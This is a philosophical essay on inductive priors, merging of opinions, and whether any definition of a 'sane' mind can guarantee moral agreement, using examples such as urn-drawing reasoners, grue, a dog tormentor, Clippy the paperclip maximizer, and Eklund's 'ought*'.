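If you always bet on the colour that is ahead, and don't bet when there is a tie, then over three balls you gain two points on red-red-red, break even on red-red-white, and lose one point on each of red-white-red and red-white-white. The large gain is easy to notice, but the more common small losses cancel it out. Someone who always bets on the colour that is behind also averages zero. You can expect induction to succeed only if you start out thinking some sequences are more likely than others.

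### Whether the order matters

One way to do this is to require exchangeability, which means giving the same probability to any two sequences that contain the same number of reds, whatever their order. This excludes Mira. She gives 1/8 to red-red-white but 1/6 to red-white-red, although each has two reds and one white. (With only two balls she would pass, because she gives 1/3 to both red-white and white-red.)

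Exchangeability doesn't exclude Hal, who gives every sequence of a given length the same probability. It also allows a dogmatist who is certain that every ball will be red. We can exclude the dogmatist by also requiring a sane reasoner to give every finite sequence a probability above zero, but as Neth points out, Hal meets this requirement too.

Exchangeability is also too strict to be a general requirement for sanity. Suppose the machine produces red, white, red, white, and so on for a thousand balls. A sensible person would notice the pattern, but Lucy will stay close to 1/2 for ever, because her rule only counts the colours. Mira does slightly better than Lucy here. After red-white-red, Lucy gives 3/5 to red and Mira gives 3/5 to white, and the next ball is white. Assuming exchangeability is therefore a judgement about the process you are watching, and it is sensible for balls from a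 well-shaken urn but foolish for traffic lights.

### Simplicity and grue

A simplicity prior avoids these problems by favouring hypotheses with short descriptions. In one common version, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its probability. "Every ball is red" and "the colours alternate" are both short, but to describe a typical jumbled sequence of a hundred draws you have to list the colours one by one. Someone with this prior can therefore learn either pattern from a modest amount of evidence.

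Hal doesn't have such a prior, since he gives a hundred reds in a row the same probability as any particular jumble, about 1 in 10³⁰. (Lucy gives it 1 in 101.)

Some of Yudkowsky's strange minds think simpler theories are less likely. They can't apply this to every hypothesis, because there are infinitely many and their probabilities have to add up to 1. The probabilities must therefore eventually shrink as the hypotheses get more complex. But a mind could still think more complex hypotheses are more likely among all those anyone will ever consider.

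A bigger difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with the word "grue". In Neth's version, an emerald is *grue* if it is the first one observed and green, or observed later and blue. It is *bleen* if it is the first one observed and blue, or observed later and green. We have to explain "grue" using two colours and the order of observation, so "All emeralds are grue" may look like a complicated hypothesis despite its short wording. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" just as indirectly, as "grue if observed first, and bleen if observed later".

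Suppose these people give the same probability to every number of grue emeralds, as Lucy does with red balls. If they are going to see two emeralds and the first is green, their probability that the second is green falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With two observations, their prior is the same as Mira's, with green and blue for red and white. With three, the priors differ, because the grue-speakers give 1/4 to green-blue-blue and Mira gives 1/6 to red-white-white. Mira seemed to be reasoning backwards, but the grue-speakers can say that they expect the future to resemble the past, and that we are the ones who expect emeralds to change from grue to bleen.

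Requiring exchangeability doesn't show that our prior is better than theirs either. We can say that the order of greens and blues shouldn't affect the probability of a sequence, but they can say the same about the order of grues and bleens. Their version allows their prior and excludes ours. Hal's prior, which some of Neth's students suggested calling the "Hume point", satisfies both versions.

Neth does describe a reply that doesn't depend on vocabulary. If someone picks emeralds at random, and the emeralds' colours don't depend on when we look at them, then green-blue should be as likely as blue-green. A grue-speaker who is certain of the first and rules out the second has misunderstood the situation. But it isn't clear what entitles us to assume, before we have looked at any emeralds, that their colours don't depend on when we look. As Neth says, a subjectivist will think there is no objective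 way to choose between the two kinds of exchangeability.

Defenders of simplicity priors can also say that the choice of programming language makes only a limited difference. If a translator from one language into another takes 50 bits to write, any hypothesis needs at most 50 more bits in the second language than in the first. But if each bit halves a hypothesis's probability, two reasoners could still assign the same hypothesis initial probabilities that differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

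### Whether shared evidence brings agreement

Different starting points might not matter if enough evidence always overcame them. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems to support this idea. Suppose two Bayesians watch the same endless stream of evidence and agree about what is possible, meaning that they assign probability zero to exactly the same things. Then each assigns probability 1 to their forecasts of the whole future getting closer and closer together.

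QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates a sceptic who starts by giving 1/9 to a coin landing heads and an optimist who gives 8/9. The coin in the simulation lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 flips, the two differ by only about one percentage point over the next flip, though by up to 23 points over some claims about the more distant future. (The lecture notes that for a coin with one fixed bias, strictly, a different theorem explains why they come together.)

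Lucy, Hal and Mira don't satisfy the condition. Hal is certain that exactly half the balls will be red in the long run, as he would be for a fair coin. Lucy thinks the proportion is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so she gives zero probability to exactly half. Mira is also certain that the proportion will be half, because she always expects the colour that is behind to catch up.

Hal and Mira disagree about how close the numbers of reds and whites will stay. After a hundred balls, the typical gap is about 10 on Hal's probabilities and about 6 on Mira's. Over an endless run, each is certain of a pattern that the other rules out. If the machine produces equal numbers of reds and whites, all three will end up giving a probability of about 1/2 that the next ball is red. If it produces only reds, Lucy's and Mira's probabilities will move as far apart as they can, and the theorem gives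 us no reason to expect otherwise.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain the condition by imagining that the reasoners bet. Whenever their forecasts differ by some fixed amount, they can agree on a bet that both expect to win. If they keep differing for ever, each is certain of coming out ahead in the long run, which the other thinks impossible. Requiring them to agree about what is possible is much more demanding than banning dogmatism. With only three balls, Hal looks very open-minded because he treats every sequence alike, but over an endless run he is certain of the exact proportion of reds. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary, as well as sufficient, for this kind of agreement.

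The theorem partly addresses the grue problem. If a grue-speaker and a green-speaker each give some probability to every hypothesis on the same list, and to nothing else, they agree about what is possible and can expect their opinions to converge eventually. But this requires them to start with the same list, and the theorem gives no bound on how long convergence will take.

We might also require sane reasoners to agree about what is possible. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that rationality doesn't require this. With infinitely many possibilities of the kind that arise here, everyone has to give some of them probability zero, and we would need a reason to say which ones.

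They also show that a finite amount of shared evidence can make people disagree more. To adapt one of their examples, suppose Ann thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a locked box contains a ring, and Bill thinks there is a 90 per cent chance. A fair coin will be tossed, and they consider the claim that either it will land heads and the ring is in the box, or it will land tails and the ring isn't. Both give this claim 50 per cent. The coin lands heads, so the claim is now true only if the ring is in the box. Ann and Bill have seen the same evidence and updated correctly, but Ann now gives the claim 10 per cent and Bill gives it 90.

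### One rational response or several

Even if evidence doesn't lead all coherent reasoners to agree, it might still determine what they ought to believe. According to *uniqueness*, a given body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to any claim rational. On this view, if Ann and Bill had the same evidence about the box, at least one of them was irrational before anybody tossed the coin. Permissivists think that evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude, so Ann and Bill may both be rational.

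Extreme permissivism, the view that any coherent prior is rational, is hard to believe. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that, on some priors, all our evidence about the 2008 American presidential election strongly suggests that John McCain beat Barack Obama. It doesn't seem rational to conclude that McCain won, so there must be something wrong with those priors. Schwarz says it isn't hard to list constraints on rational priors, such as favouring simple theories and expecting what we haven't observed to resemble what we have. He then asks where such a list comes from.

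A list like this may still leave more than one acceptable prior. Suppose Lucy has a more cautious colleague who uses the rule (*r* + 2)/(*n* + 4) because he thinks machines with a fairly even mixture of colours are more common than extreme ones. After three reds, he gives another red a probability of 5/7, while she gives it 4/5. After a hundred reds, their probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. If neither knows anything about the machine, it is hard to believe that one of them must be irrational. A defender of uniqueness can say that there is a correct answer and we don't know how to work it out, but then has to explain why we should think there is one.

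The best reason to think that evidence permits only one rational conclusion concerns the search for truth. Suppose a juror believes that her evidence makes it equally rational to find the defendant guilty or innocent. It seems she could toss a coin to choose a verdict and be no less rational than if she thought about the case. A permissivist, who thinks the same evidence can make opposite conclusions rational, can reply that the juror already has standards for weighing evidence and trusts them to lead her to the truth more often than a coin would. But the juror also has to admit that someone with different standards who reaches the opposite verdict is just as rational, and it is awkward to admit this while remaining confident that the defendant did it.

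Whichever side is right about the juror, both can say that Mira is not sane, even though her beliefs fit together. In Worsnip's terms, she is structurally rational but not substantively rational, because she doesn't respond correctly to her evidence. A hundred reds in a row from a machine she knows nothing about are a reason to expect another, whatever her prior implies. So if sanity requires learning from experience, it requires some substantive rationality even before we consider morality.

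This doesn't show that sanity also requires caring about a dog's pain, or believing that cruelty is wrong. But anyone who calls the tormentor sane merely because his attitudes fit together should say the same about Mira. If they think she is insane and he isn't, they need to explain the difference. One difference is that Mira, like the young-Earth creationist, will make bad predictions if the reds keep coming, while the tormentor needn't make any bad predictions.

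## Whether a definition of sanity makes agreement true by stipulation

We could add a requirement to the definition of sanity that excludes Mira. We could just as easily add one that excludes the tormentor, and then every sane reasoner would accept that cruelty is wrong. This looks like cheating, but every definition of sanity has to exclude somebody, so it isn't obvious what makes it cheating.

The temptation to define sanity so that agreement follows is strongest for people who, as Yudkowsky says at the start of *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, can't accept a disagreement that would persist even in principle. They usually speak only of "sufficiently sane/intelligent" minds. A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* replied that this phrase seemed to mean only that a mind uses modus ponens, has inductive priors and so on. The commenter called it "a dodge,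 at best" to refuse to count anything else as a mind, since we would just be declaring that whatever our favourite arguments fail to convince isn't a mind.

The critic argued that not every possible mind would come to accept that cruelty is wrong. All sane minds may accept it, but perhaps only because whoever defined "sane" left out the minds that disagree. The critic compared this to announcing that every mind finds ice cream delicious and, on meeting one that didn't, saying that it lacked some essential property and was hardly a mind at all.

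The critic objected to how people choose the criteria for being an X. Somebody replied, correctly, that it is not viciously circular to argue that something is an X because it meets all the criteria, but this does not address the objection.

### What follows from a definition

A claim can follow from a definition and still be informative. The definition of a prime number implies that 1,957 isn't prime, which is a necessary truth but not a trivial one. In the parable of the pebble-sorters, two countries went to war before anyone noticed that 1,957 wasn't prime.

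Suppose one of their generals defined a "glorious" number as one that is prime or equal to 1,957. Nobody could then dispute that 1,957 is glorious. But the general has discovered nothing about 1,957, and his enemies can still ask why anyone should build glorious heaps.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is informative in the same way. They derived agreement from a description of two Bayesians that doesn't mention agreement, and someone could understand the description without guessing the result. So a definition of sanity can imply agreement about cruelty without being flawed for that reason. The objection is that the agreement may be true only by stipulation, like the claim that 1,957 is glorious.

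### Thin, thick and moralised definitions

One participant in the 2013 discussions said that you have to draw the line somewhere between a tape recorder that shouts "2 + 2 = 5!" forever and a class that contains only your own brain. Where you draw it determines which arguments, if any, persuade everyone in the class.

A thin definition requires consistent beliefs, a disposition to use modus ponens, and probabilities that obey the axioms. None of this concerns dogs, so it would be astonishing to learn that every mind with these qualities would condemn the tormentor. Unfortunately, it seems to be false, since Caligula apparently has them all. A thinly sane mind could start by giving "cruelty is wrong" a probability of one in a million and never meet anything that it counted as evidence for it. (Gewirth would say that consistency and agency together are enough, but his argument seems to need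 something more.)

A thick definition of sanity adds abilities that people need for subjects other than morality. Sane minds might have to favour simple hypotheses, learn from long runs of observations, imagine unfamiliar situations accurately and notice when they believe something only because they want to. We can defend all of these requirements with examples about coins, bridges and medical diagnoses. We could then choose our sane minds by watching them learn about urns and traffic lights, and afterwards show them the observations that support relativity. If they all came to accept the theory, that would be a discovery, because nobody chose them for their opinions about space and time. For the same reason, it would be a very interesting discovery if they all came to accept that cruelty is wrong. But nobody has shown that they would, and Clippy, which is excellent at learning about urns,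 may never form a moral belief.

A moralised definition of sanity contains either the moral conclusion or something that guarantees it. Hardly anyone would openly define a sane mind as one that condemns cruelty, so the guarantee is usually built into the meaning of another word. In one forum discussion, a participant defended the claim that Clippy couldn't both understand suffering and cause it for the sake of paperclips. The participant said that understanding suffering with empathy means suffering along with whoever is suffering, and that we shouldn't restrict "understand" to being able to model and predict. Someone replied that a person who wants "rational" to include "moral" is disagreeing about the word "rationality", not about the thing it refers to.

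That reply is a little too quick, because there may be something about pain that you can't know until you vividly imagine it. But a sadist might vividly imagine his victim's pain and enjoy it all the more. If understanding suffering means imagining it vividly, he is sane and still isn't moved to stop. If it means minding the suffering, he isn't sane, but only because the definition now requires him to mind.

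The same proposal can be read as thick or moralised. A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* suggested that a sane mind has "a sufficient tendency to form true inferences" from a wide enough variety of evidence. This definition doesn't mention modus ponens, so "sane minds use modus ponens" isn't true merely by definition. We expect sane minds to use modus ponens because we think it leads to truths, and if there could be a world in which it didn't, a sane mind there would do without it. Another commenter asked whether Clippy counts as insufficiently sane, since it fails to form true inferences about morality.

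Suppose a reasoner counts as sane if it passes an exam that covers a hundred subjects equally, one of which is ethics. If the pass mark is 90%, a reasoner can get every ethics question wrong and still count as sane, so sane reasoners may disagree about cruelty. If the pass mark is 100%, sane reasoners agree about cruelty by definition, and whoever sets the exam has to decide which answers about cruelty are correct.

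### How to test a definition

One good test of whether a definition of sanity makes moral agreement true by stipulation is to hide a reasoner's moral views and see whether an examiner can still decide if it is sane. She can under a thin or thick definition, but not under one that requires the reasoner to be right about everything, because she would then have to check its moral views too.

Blind marking matters because agreement is evidence only if you didn't select for it. Suppose you think there is a 1/2 probability that cruelty is wrong, and that a group of careful reasoners would all call it wrong with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. If you learn that they do all call it wrong, your probability should rise to 3/4. But if you chose them because they call cruelty wrong, they were certain to agree in either case, and your probability should stay at 1/2.

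A definition that fails this test can still be sensible. We need to know the answers to sums to judge whether someone is numerate, so the agreement of numerate people is poor evidence that 7 + 5 = 12. But we have better evidence, because we can check the sum by counting. Parfit and Chappell can say something similar about minds that respond to reasons. They can't use the agreement of such minds to support their moral views, but they rely on other arguments.

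We can also ask whether cases outside the dispute justify each requirement. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, Diogenes brought a plucked chicken to the Academy, and the words "with broad flat nails" were added to the definition. The addition was fair because everyone already agreed that a chicken isn't a man, and it is fair to exclude Mira for much the same reason. But someone who adds a requirement in order to exclude the tormentor is assuming an answer to the question in dispute.

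Success outside ethics isn't a perfectly neutral standard because, as one commenter pointed out, counter-inductive minds do well in counter-inductive worlds. To say which minds tend to succeed, we need a view about which worlds are likely. Mira won't share our view, but the tormentor, the vet and Clippy all will, so relying on it here doesn't favour any of those three over the others.

The hardest test of a definition of sanity is whether a rival could use the same method to support different values. Suppose Clippy's admirers call a mind *clip-sane* if it is consistent, learns from experience and appreciates the importance of paperclips. All clip-sane minds agree that paperclips matter most. If our definition of sanity differs from theirs only in the last requirement, our proof that sane minds condemn cruelty is no better than their proof about paperclips. Thin and thick definitions pass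 this test because neither has a requirement that can be filled with whatever value one prefers.

Some requirements for sanity look neutral until their terms are defined. A defender of convergence thought that a truly rational Clippy, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, would realise that its goal is arbitrary and unworthy of its abilities. "Arbitrary" could mean treating similar cases differently, but Clippy doesn't do that, since it wants every possible paperclip, wherever and whenever it might exist. The word could also mean "not worth pursuing", but someone who shares Clippy's goal could say the same about looking after dogs.

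### Proposals from the 2013 threads

One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* wanted to consider only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment. A mind that doesn't want to die, knows that a certain poison would kill it, and concludes that it should drink the poison will soon die. The commenter suggested defining a functioning mind as one that gets what it desires more often than it would if it didn't desire it. An examiner could apply this definition without having any moral opinions, and it gives us a reason to expect functioning minds to use modus ponens.

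But Clippy functions superbly, and the commenter admitted seeing no immediate way to derive anything interesting about morality from the proposal. Functioning well doesn't even guarantee that a mind will listen to good arguments. Someone else in the thread observed that people often do better by ignoring them, for example when their job depends on not understanding something. Another participant proposed, perhaps not very seriously, that a mind is sane if it is effective enough to threaten one's values. The flu virus meets that definition, although, as somebody implied in reply, it can't be taught mathematics.

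A more ambitious version specifies the environment. One participant argued that agents will need morality, in a broad sense, if they live in a society, can cause each other pain and pleasure, and have to share limited resources. This claim passes all the tests, because we could check it by studying such agents, and Clippy's admirers would have to accept the result. Critics replied that this argument assumes agents of roughly equal power. A much stronger agent might do best to take as much from the others as it could while keeping them productive, which one critic called a "conqueror morality". The tormentor has that kind of power over his dog, which can't retaliate, refuse to trade or vote.

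In another of the discussions, a reader who had studied Kant's ethics for some years suggested that an argument is universally compelling if no mind can have reasons to reject it while keeping its beliefs coherent. Anyone who denied the conclusion would be believing a contradiction. The reader's best example was the principle that contradictions are never true. If the principle were false, some contradiction would be true, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the principle would follow too. (Graham Priest, who thinks that some contradictions are true, denies that everything follows from them.)

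This proposal requires only that the minds in the class be coherent, so nobody could say it was rigged to produce agreement. But it is hard to find a moral argument that qualifies. A critic pointed out that a mind that starts out certain a conclusion is false can stay coherent by giving up whatever supports it. "The dog is in agony, and there is nothing wrong with what I'm doing" doesn't look like a contradiction, and the proposal doesn't help us find a hidden one.

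The same reader also offered to limit the claim to minds capable of behaviour that we can evaluate morally, even if these were a tiny fraction of all minds. The tormentor has such a mind, since we are evaluating his behaviour, and he isn't persuaded. The Kantian can say that the tormentor is committed to the conclusion anyway, but the argument for this has to come from Kant rather than from the definition. If "capable of moral behaviour" instead means able to see that some acts are wrong and avoid them for that reason, the definition is moralised, because it excludes anyone who can't see this.

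Another defender of convergence restricted the claim to agents who are interested in settling moral questions. An opponent objected that this amounts to defining a set of moral claims and announcing that everyone interested in them will converge on them. The defender replied that "agents interested in mathematical questions" is an equally harmless restriction, and that being interested in a question doesn't commit you to an answer. That seems fair, since we can tell that someone is interested in whether cruelty is wrong without knowing what they will conclude. But for the same reason, the restriction doesn't give us agreement. Smith's imaginary philosophers Shinger and Shcanlon disagreed even though they were as interested in moral questions as anyone could be.

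Someone offered sociopaths as a counterexample to moral convergence, because they can be good at achieving their goals and so don't seem to reason badly. A defender of convergence had already argued that sociopaths are less rational than other people because they have more egocentric bias. A critic suspected that the defender was judging people's rationality by how well their reasoning led to a morality the defender already accepted.

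Whether the critic was right depends on what egocentric bias is. It could be a tendency to make factual mistakes, such as overestimating how much of the housework you do or how much your colleagues admire you. A psychologist could measure this without any opinion about cruelty, and it would be reasonable to count it against someone's sanity. But nobody in the exchange produced evidence that sociopaths have more of it, and one participant, who said they weren't a psychologist, thought it sounded more like narcissistic personality disorder. Alternatively, egocentric bias could be a tendency to give your own interests more weight than other people's. Sociopaths presumably have more of that, but it is a bias, in the sense of an error, only if other people's interests deserve equal weight, which is a moral claim.

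A diagnosis wouldn't settle the matter either. As the same participant noted, psychologists define disorders partly by how much they interfere with daily life, and someone's life can go badly because they reason poorly or because they want things that other people won't tolerate. The charge of egocentrism also wouldn't apply to Clippy, which would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips in the end.

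The convergence defender's fallback was that only a clear majority of rational minds need to converge. This would make sociopaths much less of a problem if we were counting human beings. But if we are counting possible minds, we need a way to decide what proportion of them are like us, and different ways of grouping the possibilities give different majorities, as they did with red and white balls.

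### Why a mind outside the class should care

Suppose someone finds a definition of sanity that passes all the tests, and every mind that satisfies it condemns cruelty. The tormentor doesn't condemn cruelty, so by this definition he isn't sane. He may then ask what is so good about being sane, just as Enoch's shmagent asks what is so good about being an agent. We have an answer for Mira, since she wants to win her bets and keeps losing them. But if the tormentor predicts as well as anyone and gets what he wants, we can't point to anything he is missing by his own standards.

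One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* said that Clippy knows what it should do but cares only about what it "clippyshould" do. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, takes the possibility of such words seriously. He imagines a community that uses "ought\*" where we use "ought". The two words have what he calls the same normative role, meaning that they share whatever distinguishes our use of words like "ought" from our use of words like "steel", but they apply to different acts.

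In his review of Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson explains the problem through Bad Guy, who lives in such a community. Bad Guy uses "ought\*" to settle what to do, just as we use "ought", and he criticises people who ignore it. His words therefore don't just state the rules of a horrible game that he enjoys, which we could criticise him for choosing to play. If we tell him that he ought not to have hurt someone, he agrees, and correctly points out that he did what he ought\* to have done. If we say that he had a reason to stop, he says that he had no reason\* to. He can answer every criticism we make in our terms with a criticism of us in his, and nobody has said anything false. McPherson calls this symmetry alarming.

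The same point applies to sanity. If a sane mind is one that recognises what it ought to do, Bad Guy's neighbours can call a mind sane\* if it recognises what it ought\* to do. This is worse for a realist than clip-sanity, because she can deny the claim by Clippy's admirers that paperclips *matter*, whereas Bad Guy's neighbours needn't say anything she would deny.

Eklund thinks this is compatible with "mere realism", his name for the view that there are objective facts about what we ought to do. There could be mind-independent facts about that and also about what we ought\* to do. The problem is for what he calls "ardent realism", the view that reality itself somehow favours doing what we ought to do. He admits that this description is impressionistic, but it does seem to be what many realists want when they say that Bad Guy is getting something wrong.

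An ardent realist has to say that "ought" is privileged over "ought\*". If "privileged" means that we ought to use the word, Bad Guy can reply that his word is the one we ought\* to use. If it means that the word has some descriptive feature, such as picking out a more fundamental property, it isn't clear why that should matter to someone deciding what to do. Bad Guy can also name a different feature that his word has.

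One response is to deny that there could be a word like "ought\*". Perhaps any two words with the same normative role must pick out the same acts. In that case Bad Guy's word means "ought", and either he or we are mistaken about what he ought to do. McPherson reports that Eklund finds this the most defensible option for an ardent realist but sees serious difficulties with it. Leading theories of reference allow factors other than normative role, such as what causes people to use a word, to help determine what it refers to. It is also mysterious how a word's role in guiding action could fix which acts it picks out. Even if it did, other communities might organise their lives around concepts with no counterparts among ours, and we could still wonder which system to adopt.

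McPherson (2018) argues in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* that this theory about words would do nothing to secure ardent realism, and that the realist can meet Eklund's challenge without it. The theory might not be enough because people can talk about the same thing without reality favouring it. If some law of language made every community's "ought" pick out whatever produces the most food, everyone would be talking about the same thing, but this wouldn't show that reality favours producing food.

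The realist's more natural answer is that some properties really are normative, and "ought" refers to one of them while "ought\*" doesn't. The dog's agony is a reason to stop tormenting it. Bad Guy can truly say that it isn't a reason\*, but a reason\* is no more a kind of reason than a toy duck is a kind of duck. Eklund replies that Bad Guy can call his own properties normative\*. McPherson notes that Eklund dismisses the realist's answer in a single paragraph, although this dismissal is one of the central moves of his book.

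Parfit or Chappell could well say that Bad Guy's reply shows only that he can construct sentences with the same form as ours, which they never denied. If someone asks why we should follow reasons rather than reasons\*, they can answer that we have reason to. That is a good answer for anyone already asking about reasons. If the questioner wants an answer without normative words, it is doubtful that any question remains, and Eklund himself suspects that none does.

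But this suspicion is uncomfortable for an ardent realist, because if there is no further question, there is nothing more for reality to favour. The tormentor could agree that he ought to stop, and add that he acts on "ought\*" instead. A mere realist could tell him that he is wronging the dog and has a decisive reason to stop, but he would agree with that too, so she would have no false belief to correct.

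## Whether moral facts could be found out as logical and empirical facts are

Even if there are mind-independent facts about what we ought to do, a realist still has to explain how anyone could know them. A doctor who misses a fracture can look at the X-ray again, and a general who thinks 1,957 is prime can divide it by 19. It is harder to say what the tormentor could check. Many people conclude that moral beliefs are harder to justify than beliefs about bones and numbers, and defenders of moral facts often reply that beliefs about bones and numbers face the same problem.

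### The parity argument

Nobody can justify "cruelty is wrong" to someone who accepts no moral claims at all, but induction and logic have the same problem. Nobody can justify induction without relying on it, or argue someone who rejects modus ponens, like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, into accepting it. If lacking a neutral justification disqualifies a belief, we also have to give up expecting the sun to rise. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument because it defends moral beliefs by showing that other beliefs we accept lack the same kind of justification.

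Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, uses the strategy to argue for moral facts, with epistemic facts (facts about what we have reason to believe) as the companions:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

The first premise depends on why people doubt moral facts. An error theorist may find it incredible that the tormentor has a reason to stop regardless of what he wants. But a flat-earther seems to have a reason to believe that the Earth is round regardless of what he wants. If the first reason is too strange to exist, so is the second. In 3:16 AM's *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*, Cuneo defends the second premise by arguing that rejecting it might involve denying that any belief could be irrational or justified.

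*Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, a survey of the debate, describes attacks on both premises. David Papineau compares epistemic reasons to the rules of chess. You ought to follow the evidence if you want the truth, just as you ought to move your queen if you want to win, but neither "ought" binds someone who doesn't have that aim. Chris Heathwood thinks that a reason to believe something may simply be whatever makes it more likely, but that "wrong" has no such translation. It is unclear whether his translation works either, because we have to say how likely a claim must be, and given what information. If the answer is "likely enough to make belief reasonable, given what the believer is justified in relying on", the translation still uses normative words. *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity* defends the first premise against Heathwood, while *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory*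 (2018) reconsiders it.

Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer reject the second premise. They accept that nobody has a reason to believe anything, including their own theory, but say there can still be excellent evidence for it. This is less implausible than it sounds, since they can agree that smoke makes fire likely. In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, Cowie finds a tension between the two premises. One way to see the tension is that if we believe in epistemic facts because inquiry can't do without them, that reason may not extend to moral facts.

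### What makes it unreasonable to expect grue

Chappell has used the parity argument against someone who thought that every "should" depends on a goal. The opponent said that belief has a built-in goal, to represent the world accurately, and that morality doesn't. Chappell asked what makes it unreasonable to expect emeralds to be grue, meaning green until 2030 and blue after that.

Even if every emerald found after 2030 turns out to be blue, it was reasonable in 2025 to expect green ones. The grue-speaker, who expected blue ones, wanted true beliefs as much as we did and ended up with them, so neither his goal nor his results can explain why his expectation was unreasonable. There seems to be a further fact about which expectation the evidence supported. Anyone who accepts this already believes in one fact of the kind that looked suspicious in ethics.

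The opponent could say that the grue-speaker is unreasonable only by our standards. Chappell finds that incredible, but it is consistent. The opponent's other answer was that we can't argue without using epistemic standards, whereas we can easily describe people with different moral standards. We may need some epistemic standards, such as consistency, to argue, but the grue-speaker can argue as well as anyone.

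Induction does have an advantage over ethics, though. When 2030 comes, either we or the grue-speaker will be surprised, and the loser will know it, whereas the tormentor may never be surprised by anything. Logic has a different advantage. A person who stopped making inferences couldn't go on thinking, while error theorists seem to manage quite well without moral facts. (Enoch would say that they rely on normative truths whenever they deliberate.)

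So the parity argument refutes anyone whose only objection is that moral beliefs lack a neutral justification. It doesn't show that those beliefs have whatever else makes induction and logic respectable. Nor does parity alone show that either moral or epistemic facts exist. As *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* points out, someone could also run the argument backwards. If you are surer that there are no moral facts than that there are epistemic ones, the first premise gives you a reason to give up both.

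### The child in the barrel

In an example from the 2013 discussions, a man who might use a barrel for target practice learns that a child is hiding in it. He should become much more confident that shooting at the barrel is wrong, so moral beliefs can respond to evidence.

They do so only because of what he already believed. Suppose he was 99 per cent sure of the principle that it is wrong to shoot at children for fun, and thought there was one chance in a thousand that the barrel contained a child. If shooting is wrong only when both are true, he began by giving "it would be wrong to shoot" a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Finding the child raises this to 99 per cent, but his confidence in the principle hasn't changed. Another man, who gave the principle 1 per cent, would be only 1 per cent sure that he shouldn't shoot after finding the child.

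Learning about the world requires prior assumptions too, and Hal, who lacked the right ones, learned nothing from a hundred red balls. The worry about ethics is that we may all be like him when it comes to moral principles. Let M be a principle and E some non-moral evidence. If your prior makes them independent, then P(M and E) = P(M) × P(E), and so:

*P(M|E) = P(M and E) / P(E) = P(M)*

If this holds for all the non-moral evidence you could ever collect, then no amount of studying dogs or reading history would change how sure you are of M, whether you are a saint or the tormentor.

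The axioms of probability allow such a prior but don't require it. You might instead think that careful people are more likely to come to believe M if it is true. Their belief would then be evidence for M, even though it is a fact about psychology. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't rule this out, because you are treating their belief as a sign of M and not deducing M from it, though you need some reason to think it is a sign.

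### Sinhababu's route from psychology to ethics

Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, tries to supply that reason in three stages. We first divide up the psychological processes that produce beliefs, such as vision, introspection and wishful thinking. We then measure each process's truth ratio, the proportion of its beliefs that are true. Finally, we use that ratio to estimate how likely the process's moral beliefs are to be true.

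The answer depends on whether a method's reliability or unreliability on one subject carries over to another. Sinhababu imagines Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after he dies and expects a future society to revive him. Ed admits that this is wishful thinking and that wishful thinking has misled him about sport, money and love, but says that it has never been wrong about frozen heads. He is obviously fooling himself. Galileo's critics could similarly have said that a telescope that was reliable for viewing ships might not be reliable for viewing moons. But in 1676, long before anyone could check by travelling to a moon, Ole Rømer used telescopic observations of one of Jupiter's moons to estimate the speed of light, and came within 30 per cent of the correct value.

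We can't measure a process's truth ratio by counting its true moral beliefs, because we would already have to know which ones were true. Sinhababu proposes two other methods, one of which is to check the non-moral beliefs the same process produces. For example, people are bad at thinking about large numbers, and often put a million halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line. In one study, people offered a median of $80 to save 2,000 seabirds from an oil spill, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If the same process produces both results, we should distrust our feeling that the largest disaster is hardly worse than the smallest.

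The other method is to look for contradictions among the beliefs a process produces. If a process leads half the people who use it to believe that genocide is permissible and half to believe that it isn't, at most half of these beliefs are true, whichever side is right. Even a belief that nobody disputes, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, would lose support if it came from the same emotional process that has led other people to approve of genocide.

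Sinhababu illustrates where all this might lead. Introspection is very reliable about what our experiences are like, for example how loud a sound seems. Suppose psychologists found that the belief that pleasure is good also comes from introspection, and that all our other basic moral beliefs come from an emotional process full of contradictions. We should then become hedonists. He doesn't claim that psychologists have found this. (A hedonist could still condemn the tormentor, since the dog presumably suffers more than he enjoys himself.)

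The premises don't include the claim that pleasure is good, so none of them is a moral premise in the ordinary sense. But the argument depends on introspection staying reliable when its subject is goodness, and a sceptic will object to that. A telescope that is reliable for ships is also reliable for moons because light from both enters it in the same way. If we can feel goodness in a pleasure, as we can hear the loudness of a sound, introspection might detect it too. If goodness is a fact with no effects, as Parfit thinks, introspection receives nothing from it that corresponds to the light.

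Clippy's admirers could use the same method. They might say they believe more paperclips are better because they have counted the paperclips, and counting is extremely reliable. We would answer that counting shows how many paperclips there are, not whether it is good to have more. The sceptic says much the same about introspection and pleasure.

Sinhababu replies that induction could conceivably fail here, but that people who bet against it lose more than they win. He mentions a case in which it probably does fail. The process that makes people good at detecting other human minds may also lead them to believe in gods.

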